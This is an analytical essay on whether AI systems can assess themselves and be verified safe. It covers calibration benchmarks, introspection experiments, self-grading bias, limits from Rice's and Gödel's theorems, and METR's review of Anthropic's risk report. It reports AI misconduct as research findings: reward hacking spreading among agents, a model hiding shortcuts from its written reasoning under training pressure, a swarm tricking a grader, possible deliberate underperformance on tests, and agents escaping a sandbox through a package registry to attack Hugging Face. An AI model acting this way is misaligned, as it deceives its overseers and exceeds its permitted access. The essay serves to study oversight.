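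Kreisel's doubt about which statistical principles to use has less force here than it had for formal systems, because an engineer can often draw test cases at random from the cases the system will face. But the test cases must be representative, and a system that can tell a test from ordinary use might behave differently in the two. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers this possibility in a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance.

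What a clean record shows also depends on how many failures the check detects. Suppose that a system checks its own work, never rejects a good result, and misses 80 per cent of its failures. If its true failure rate is p, it detects failures at a rate of 0.2p, and a clean record directly limits only that lower rate. After n clean trials, the limit on p is 15/n, so 300 clean trials show that the failure rate is at most about 5 per cent. If the check misses every failure, no number of clean trials sets any limit.

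### Stated confidence

A model can also assess itself by estimating how likely its answer is to be right. Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that language models could do this fairly well when prompted suitably. A model is calibrated if its estimates match how often it is right. For example, about 70 per cent of the answers to which it assigns a 70 per cent probability should be right. A common measure of such estimates is the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Someone who guesses at random among four options and always states a probability of 25 per cent scores 0.1875 on average.

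ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, three times each. Some required arithmetic or spatial reasoning. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for something that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The two best models scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question, who scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, so their stated confidence was less accurate than an honest "I am guessing" would have been. The comparison with people rests on a single volunteer, but it does suggest that good calibration is possible for a language model.

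Other tests give less favourable results. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models are overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), which tests how well AI agents answer questions, OpenAI's model has a stated confidence of about 98 per cent but is right about 82 per cent of the time. Anthropic's model is close to calibrated, but mildly overconfident when the evidence is buried. Across models from six laboratories, 120 of 167 wrong answers had a stated confidence above 80, so a user who accepted every answer above that level would have accepted 72 per cent of the wrong ones. This is close to the 80 per cent in the worked example.

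A system's confidence can be too high and still be useful, as long as it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested this on six frontier models with a task about the age of a text's author. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the answer was right or higher for wrong answers. It mostly reflected which model had answered, since some models are consistently more confident than others. The paper is a case study of one unusual task, so the result may not hold for arithmetic or programming. It cites an explanation from Xie and colleagues that training a model to imitate text tends to leave it calibrated, while training it to earn rewards makes it overconfident.

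### Forecasting which theorems one can prove

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested a model's self-assessment on unsolved problems. In August 2026 they had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 problems in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling in one or two sessions, and estimate its probability of success on each. The model then worked on them for almost three weeks. The researchers excluded eight problems that already had solutions and five with faulty or unclear statements, which left 87.

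The model's average forecast was 61.7 per cent, so it should have solved about 54 problems. It solved nine, or 10.3 per cent. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering "50 per cent" every time. Part of the gap may come from the way the model chose the problems, because anyone who picks the 100 that look most promising will pick many whose prospects she has overestimated. But a mathematician would also use such forecasts to pick promising problems. Khaitan and colleagues found that the model often mistook a plausible reduction of a problem for a proof. It gave its highest forecast, 90 per cent, to a problem that it reduced to some inequalities and could not finish.

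The forecasts did indicate which problems were easier. A randomly chosen solved problem had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen unsolved one about 71 per cent of the time. Of the 17 problems with forecasts of at least 75 per cent, the model solved four, compared with five of the other 70. A mathematician with limited computing time could use the forecasts to decide which problems to try first, but the percentages are not reliable estimates of the model's chance of solving them.

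A separate instance of the model reviewed each claimed solution, and then Lean checked a formal version. Some of the formal proofs assume geometric facts that Lean's library cannot yet express. Two further claimed solutions passed because the problem as written left out a condition. In one, setting a number *a* to zero made the equation trivial. Both answers were correct for the problem as written but didn't help solve the intended one, and the researchers counted neither.

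### Grading one's own answers

Early studies of self-grading were discouraging. Huang and colleagues reported in 2023 that models reviewing their own reasoning without outside feedback generally failed to improve it, and sometimes replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that models used as graders tended to favour their own text, and that this bias was stronger in models that were better at recognizing their own text.

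*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) tests how authorship affects a model's confidence by presenting the same answer as either the user's or the model's own. Models were consistently more confident when the answer was presented as their own. The difference was largest for a group of wrong answers, where confidence was near zero when they were presented as the user's and up to 60 per cent when they were presented as the model's.

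A model may be able to recognize a mistake and still let it pass because the mistake seems to be its own. An engineer could try giving the model its own answers to grade as if a user had written them. That might remove the bias, but it would not help where the model has a false belief, because the model would accept the false answer from anyone.

AI developers nevertheless use their models as graders, because people cannot read thousands of responses. In Anthropic's study of whether its Claude models can report their own internal states, Claude Sonnet 4 graded its own responses as well as those of other Claude models.

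### Reports about internal states

That study, by Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, had to separate real self-knowledge from plausible talk. Language models learn from text in which people describe their thoughts, so they can produce such descriptions whether or not anything inside them corresponds. Lindsey therefore altered the inside and looked for a change in the report. The method has three steps:

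1. Ask the model to talk about a word, such as "dust", and record its activations, the numbers that pass between the layers of its network. Subtract the average for other words, which leaves a pattern specific to "dust".
2. Tell the model that a researcher may inject a thought, and ask whether it detects one. While it answers, add the pattern to its activations.
3. Count a success only if the model reports an injected thought and identifies it correctly, and does so before the injected word has appeared in its answer.

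Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. Injections also did not make it say "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so they did not just make it agreeable. A Claude model served as judge, but this is less worrying than it would be with a vaguer standard, because a person can easily verify most of the criteria from the transcripts.

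Asking such a model whether somebody has tampered with it is useful mainly if it answers "yes". Suppose the chance of tampering is 50 per cent and the model detects tampering 20 per cent of the time. If it answers "no", the chance of tampering falls only to 44 per cent. A "yes" would be much stronger evidence, though by the 3/n rule, 100 trials without a false alarm still allow a false-alarm rate of up to about 3 per cent.

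False alarms may also be more common outside Lindsey's control trials. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) repeated the experiment with models whose weights are public and added a third kind of trial, in which they left the activations alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern in the original design, but they also frequently reported the obsessive prompts as injected thoughts. When given a separate option for a manipulated prompt, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Singh and colleagues conclude that the reports may reflect only that something is unusual. They could not test Claude because its activations are not accessible outside Anthropic.

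Researchers found a simpler problem in another kind of experiment, where a model learns to predict labels computed from its own activations. A basic classifier that saw only the input words predicted the labels as well as the model did, so the model could have succeeded by understanding the text, without access to its own states.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the results on privileged access mixed. In one study it describes, Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and the model did this better than a second model that had the same information about the first. But Song and colleagues found that models' judgments of whether sentences were grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. Still, some reports do depend on the states they describe. *A mechanistic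 study of language model introspection* (2026) keeps the visible text fixed, alters hidden states at different positions, and identifies internal components that influence whether a model reports an alteration and where.

In *Don't Ask* (2026), models rate their own states numerically. The ratings shift as expected when researchers push the models' activations in an emotional direction, but asking for a rating also changes the state. *Don't Ask* recommends against using such a rating as a measurement unless someone has shown that it tracks the state as it was before the question.

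### Training that changes the report

The reasoning a model writes before it answers is another kind of self-report, and developers read it for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

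*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's safety report. The run was small and not part of any released model. Features associated with shortcuts became 26 per cent more common in the model's solutions during training, so the model seems to have cheated more while writing about it less. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

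Anyone judging the model by its written reasoning would have thought it was improving. About 89 per cent of its shortcuts appeared in that reasoning at the start, and about 64 per cent at the end. Any self-report that affects a model's reward, including its stated confidence, could become misleading in the same way, because training favours whatever report gets the highest reward, whether or not it is accurate.

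### Why copies are not independent witnesses

A developer can run thousands of copies of a model and have them check one another, or count how many agree. As the calculations above show, a second opinion adds the most when its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, but copies have the same weights and often the same information.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured how cheating spreads among AI agents that can see each other's work. The agents received programming problems in which one test was faulty, so that correct code failed it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the faulty test. The only way to pass was to write code aimed at the test, which the instructions forbade. Of the agents that worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Others worked in teams with a shared record of submissions. Of those that saw a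 teammate's cheat accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

If three agents each cheated independently 7 per cent of the time, all three would cheat in roughly one in 2,900 cases. If instead the first cheated 7 per cent of the time and each of the others followed an accepted cheat 94 per cent of the time, all three would cheat in about one in 16 cases. Someone who counted their three votes as separate confirmations would badly overestimate the evidence.

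Rejecting cheats was not enough to stop agents from copying them. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the submissions and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a cheat in the record. The study's implications for checking are limited because the reviewer judged well. It only had to judge code, while the agents that copied were doing the task and had something to gain from passing. Results also differed between models, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

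Agents copied cheats written by other agents in 48 of 84 cases, compared with 11 of 84 for cheats written by the experimenters. Agents may be more likely to copy text that resembles their own, or the agents' cheats may have been more convincing code.

In the study's networks of 256 agents, cheating on the first problem rose to 30 per cent over several rounds. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. These clean trials are very weak evidence about the next problem, even though the 3/n rule would put the rate of cheating below 0.1 per cent, because they were all attempts at one problem by agents that could see their neighbours' work.

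Some copies do object when others cheat. The technology site tbreak describes a September 2026 case study of a swarm of AI agents assigned to prove theorems. After 37 genuine solutions, one agent found a way to trick the automatic grader. The trick spread through a shared library and helped the swarm clear the remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes. About 24 per cent of the agents audited the fake proofs, warned their peers, filed complaints or proposed stricter checks, but they could not stop the cheating because they had no enforcement tools.

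## What an overseer can certify from outside

An overseer can stop a system that cheats, which the agents who objected in that swarm could not do. An overseer with stronger axioms can also sometimes prove that a system is consistent, as set theory does for Peano arithmetic, whereas Gödel's second theorem prevents a consistent system from proving this about itself. The overseer has to trust the stronger axioms. It also has to understand the system well enough to reason about it, which would not be possible with Putnam's program the size of a telephone directory.

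Many safety claims do not need stronger axioms. For example, "This controller never opens more than two valves at once" is a claim about valves, and PA can prove it if the controller is simple enough. The limits on proving such claims come mainly from theorems about programs.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has a given property. This holds for any property that depends only on what a program outputs for each input, provided that some programs have it and others don't. One example is never outputting the command to open every valve. The theorem doesn't cover properties of the code itself, such as having fewer than 100 lines, which a computer can check by counting.

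Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, includes the standard proof. Applied to the dam, it runs as follows:

1. Take any program M and any input w.
2. Write a new program N that runs M on w, ignores the result, and then outputs the command to open every valve.
3. N outputs the command if and only if M halts on w.
4. A checker that could always tell whether a program ever outputs the command could therefore tell whether M halts on w. Turing proved that no program can do this for every M and w.

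The theorem doesn't apply to a checker that sometimes answers "don't know". For example, the checker could approve only programs written in a language that has no command for opening every valve. It would fail to approve many safe programs, but it would never approve an unsafe one.

The theorem also does not limit what anyone can prove about a single program. A single program is either safe or unsafe, so either a checker that always prints "safe" or one that always prints "unsafe" gives the right answer for it. The overseer has to find out which one, and a proof can settle that.

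### Proving one program safe

*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) describes the usual form of a proof that a program is safe. The proof relies on an invariant, a property that holds at the start, that every step of the program preserves, and that rules out a violation.

Suppose that a dam overflows if the water rises above 100 cm on a gauge. The water starts at 80 cm, and the inflow adds at most 5 cm an hour. If the level is above 90 cm at the start of an hour, the controller opens a spillway that removes at least 5 cm during that hour. The invariant is that every hour starts with the water at 95 cm or below:

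1. The first hour starts at 80 cm, so the invariant holds.
2. An hour that starts at 90 cm or below ends at 95 cm or below. An hour that starts between 90 and 95 cm ends no higher than it started, because the spillway removes at least as much as the inflow adds.
3. The water rises by at most 5 cm during an hour, so it never goes above 100 cm.

Each step of the proof covers only one hour, but by induction the conclusion holds for any number of hours. Kang and Kim cite two larger examples from 2009, in which Gerwin Klein and colleagues verified seL4, the core of an operating system, and Xavier Leroy verified a compiler. The developers designed both programs with a proof in mind. Kang and Kim recommend the same for any system that contains an AI agent, because a proof may be very hard to find for a program that wasn't designed to have one.

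A valid safety proof guarantees a safe system only under four conditions. The proof checker must accept only valid proofs, the axioms must be consistent, and the formal definition of safety must express what people mean by safety. These three belong to the trusted base of any machine-checked theorem. The mathematical model must also match the deployed system. The proof about the dam is valid, but the real dam could still overflow if a storm added 8 cm in an hour or the spillway jammed.

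Kang and Kim illustrate the fourth condition with an incident from July 2026. AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They got out through a package registry, the only component with limited internet access. OpenAI had tested the environment on the assumption that the registry was a channel for fetching software, but the agents found they could also make it send requests itself. A proof based on the same assumption would have been valid, but the agents would still have escaped.

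### Why a failed search proves little

The title of Kang and Kim's paper refers to a difference between finding proofs and establishing safety. "This theorem has a proof" is a Σ1 sentence, which states that at least one number passes a test a computer can run. A single proof shows it is true. "This program has no exploit" is a Π1 sentence, so a single exploit refutes it, but no finite list of failed attacks proves it.

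An AI system can propose proofs or attacks for an ordinary program to check. If a proposed proof passes, mathematicians have a proof, but if every proposed attack fails, the defender has only a record of failed attacks. Kang and Kim prove that any search that always stops after a number of attempts that can be calculated in advance will report "no violation found" for infinitely many unsafe programs, however well it chooses its attempts.

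The result does not imply that the search is wrong about the particular program an overseer is examining. Kang and Kim say that it is a misunderstanding to read undecidability as a bar to proving a particular program safe. But they also define assurance as having a proof, with no degrees, and so treat a well-tested system as no more than a "lucky guesser". This definition is too strict for ordinary faults, where 3,000 randomly chosen trials without a failure support an upper limit on the failure rate. It is more reasonable for attacks, because an attacker looks for the inputs that the tests missed.

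### Accurate, trusted and human-level

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, consider what happens when people rely on an AI system as a verifier. They use three definitions:

- A system is accurate if it never makes a false claim. It may answer "don't know".
- A group of people trusts a system if everyone in the group assumes that it is accurate. The assumption may rest on proofs, tests or both, and it may be mistaken.
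- A system is human-level if, whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance of solving it too.

They prove that no system is all three. One of their proofs concerns the task of deciding whether a program halts on every input. Let A be the AI system, and let G be a program whose input is a program P and a record T of a computation. G works in two steps:

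1. It checks whether T is a genuine record of A examining P and concluding that P always halts. If not, G halts.
2. Otherwise it runs P on the input (P, T) and outputs something different from P's output.

If A is accurate, G always halts, because checking the record takes a finite time and G runs P only when A has concluded that P always halts. But an accurate A cannot conclude that G always halts. If it did, G would have to output something different from its own output on the input (G, T), where T is the record of A reaching that conclusion. So a person who trusts A can prove that G always halts, but A has to answer "don't know".

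The argument also works for finite running times. Let H be a program that queries A about whether H will halt within a million steps, and halts only if A answers that it will not. If A gave that answer quickly, H would halt in time and A would be wrong. An accurate A therefore has to answer "don't know" unless it runs for nearly a million steps. A person who trusts A can see almost at once that H will not halt in time, because H could do so only if A answered incorrectly.

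### How much the theorem depends on trust

The person's proof that G always halts assumes that A is accurate. Without this assumption, she can prove only that if A is accurate, then G always halts, and a machine can prove that too. Putnam made this objection to Lucas. Panigrahy and Sharan say that, unlike Lucas, they do not claim that people can outdo every AI system. But they still count the person's solution as provably correct because she assumes that A is accurate and it happens to be.

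That is a generous standard. Suppose that in 1980, before Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem, a mathematician had assumed it and derived another result. Her premise would have been true, but nobody would have said that she had proved the result. The standard also makes a system's level depend on other people's attitudes. If everyone stopped trusting A, the argument would no longer show that A was below human level, even though A would still give the same answers.

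The person's solution is a proof if she can prove that A is accurate. Her advantage then comes from the axioms of that proof, and a second AI system with the same axioms could also prove that G always halts. Panigrahy and Sharan point out that developers could train a new version of A to handle G, but that the new version would have its own equivalent of G.

The theorem also depends heavily on the condition that A never makes a false claim. Suppose A is wrong about one program, G, and concludes that G always halts. Once that conclusion is on record, G calls itself forever, so anyone who trusted A and "proved" that G always halts is also wrong. The theorem therefore does not apply to a system that is right 99.9 per cent of the time.

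Panigrahy and Sharan prove a version for calibrated systems, but they define calibration strictly. For every program and input on which the system ever answers "halts", the probability that it gives that answer must be within 0.25 of the probability that the program halts. Calibration is usually averaged over many questions, so a system could be well calibrated in the usual sense and still be badly wrong about G.

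Unlike Rice's theorem, this result applies to a given deployed system, provided the system is accurate and trusted. But the problem the system cannot solve is built from its own code, and Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that it could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. The limit is also harmless for an overseer using A as a safety checker, because a checker that returns "don't know" about G has not approved anything dangerous.

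### Whether general AI systems can be certified

Gumbau Mezquita argues for a much stronger conclusion, that nobody can algorithmically certify the safety of any AI system general enough to run arbitrary programs and rewrite itself. For a system that stays fixed, the argument combines Rice's theorem with Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. Any axioms strong enough to describe such a system leave some true safety claims unproved.

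This is correct, but it does not show that the claim about a particular system is among the unproved ones. Lucas made a similar mistake when he drew a general conclusion about minds from one sentence that a machine cannot prove. One counterexample is a dam controller that can run any program. Its commands pass through a separate limiter that blocks the opening of a third valve, so an overseer can prove that the system never opens three valves by examining only the limiter.

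Gumbau Mezquita argues that restricting attention to finite machines does not help. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no program can list exactly the logical statements that are true in every finite structure, so no program can certify every safety property that holds across all possible finite hardware. But Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an exhaustive search can settle the question for one fixed finite machine, and an overseer usually has one machine to certify. Even a small memory has far too many states to search, but an invariant makes the search unnecessary.

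The argument about systems that rewrite themselves has a more serious flaw. Gumbau Mezquita considers a fixed rule that turns each program into its next version, and proves that for certain rules, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it and its next version are either both safe or both unsafe. Gumbau Mezquita then infers that no algorithm can decide whether the next version will be safe, even if the current one is known to be.

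The paper's example does not support this inference. A program in the example is "safe" if it gives an output for every input, and the rule keeps the program's output for the input 0 but makes it run forever on all other inputs. The next version is therefore never safe, so an algorithm that always answers "no" is always right. The original question is undecidable only because answering it requires finding out whether the current version is safe, which the inference takes as known.

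The conclusion does hold for some other rules. Suppose the next version ignores its input and searches for a number on which the current version outputs 0. Even if the current version always gives an output, no algorithm can decide in every case whether the search will succeed. But developers can choose which changes to allow. If a controller can rewrite its forecasting code every night but cannot alter the limiter, one proof about the limiter covers every future version. Gumbau Mezquita agrees that restricting the permitted changes can avoid the theorem, though the system loses some capacity for self-improvement.

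A small, fixed program such as con-leche can check a safety proof, though an overseer may need great ability to find one. The paper also argues that an overseer of a general AI system must itself be a general AI system, which would need its own overseer, and so on without end, but this argument doesn't account for the difference between finding a proof and checking it.

Another of the paper's theorems applies to overseers who only observe a system's behavior. For any finite set of test inputs, some program behaves correctly on all of them and badly on every other input. This is a good reason to examine the code as well. The paper concludes that whether a particular deployed system will fail in this way is an empirical question. That conclusion is much weaker than the paper's opening claim.

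### The argument from complexity

Hasan (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them, but the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity. Hasan uses x for a record of a system's input, its output and the policy the system should follow, and P(x) for the claim that the output complies with the policy.

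The main theorem states that for any sound formal system T there is a limit above which T never proves "P(x) and K(x) > n" for any x. The proof adapts one that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974:

1. Suppose that T proves such a statement for some large n.
2. A program can search through T's proofs until it finds one, and then print the x in it.
3. The program has to contain only the search procedure, the axioms of T and the number n, so for large n it is much shorter than n.
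4. K(x) is therefore less than n, and T has proved something false. This is impossible, because T is sound.

The theorem concerns the combined statement that x complies and that its complexity K(x) exceeds n. T cannot prove this statement because it cannot prove the part about complexity, so it doesn't follow, as Hasan infers, that no formal system can certify every compliant record above a given level of complexity. Suppose x contains a million random water levels, all below 95 cm, and the policy is that no level may exceed 95 cm. T can prove that x complies by comparing each number with 95, even though it cannot prove that x is highly complex. Whenever a computer can check compliance, PA can prove every true claim of compliance by calculation.

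This argument again goes from "some sentence is unprovable" to "the safety claim is unprovable". The conclusion also conflicts with Hasan's proposed solution, which is for AI systems to attach a proof of compliance to each output. If T had no proof that a certain output complied, the system could not attach one that T's checker would accept.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

None of these theorems prevents an overseer from certifying a particular AI model, but no overseer has a proof that a frontier model is safe. A proof would need a formal definition of misalignment (roughly, having aims that conflict with what people intend) and an invariant, a property that always holds, for a network with an enormous number of weights. Developers and outside reviewers therefore rely on evidence.

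In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic argues, among other things, that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent most catastrophic harm. It lists several ways it could be wrong, for example if its models recognize tests more often than it believes. Anthropic's own model, Claude, also reviewed the assessment, and the report includes that review.

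*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is by METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. METR agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the report's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. METR also saw examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the published evidence did.

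An overseer can trust a dam controller because the controller cannot open a third valve, or because it could but will not. METR's agreement rests mostly on what the models cannot do, so it will carry less weight as models become more capable. It also assumes that tests reveal what the models can do, and a misaligned model might deliberately perform badly on them.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. If Anthropic had missed or misread evidence, the reviewers could therefore have been misled too. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed no conclusions during the publication process.

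METR had much more access for its next assessments, which concerned the use of AI to speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models covered, those up to 15 July, was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but readers have to trust METR about much of what the evidence showed.
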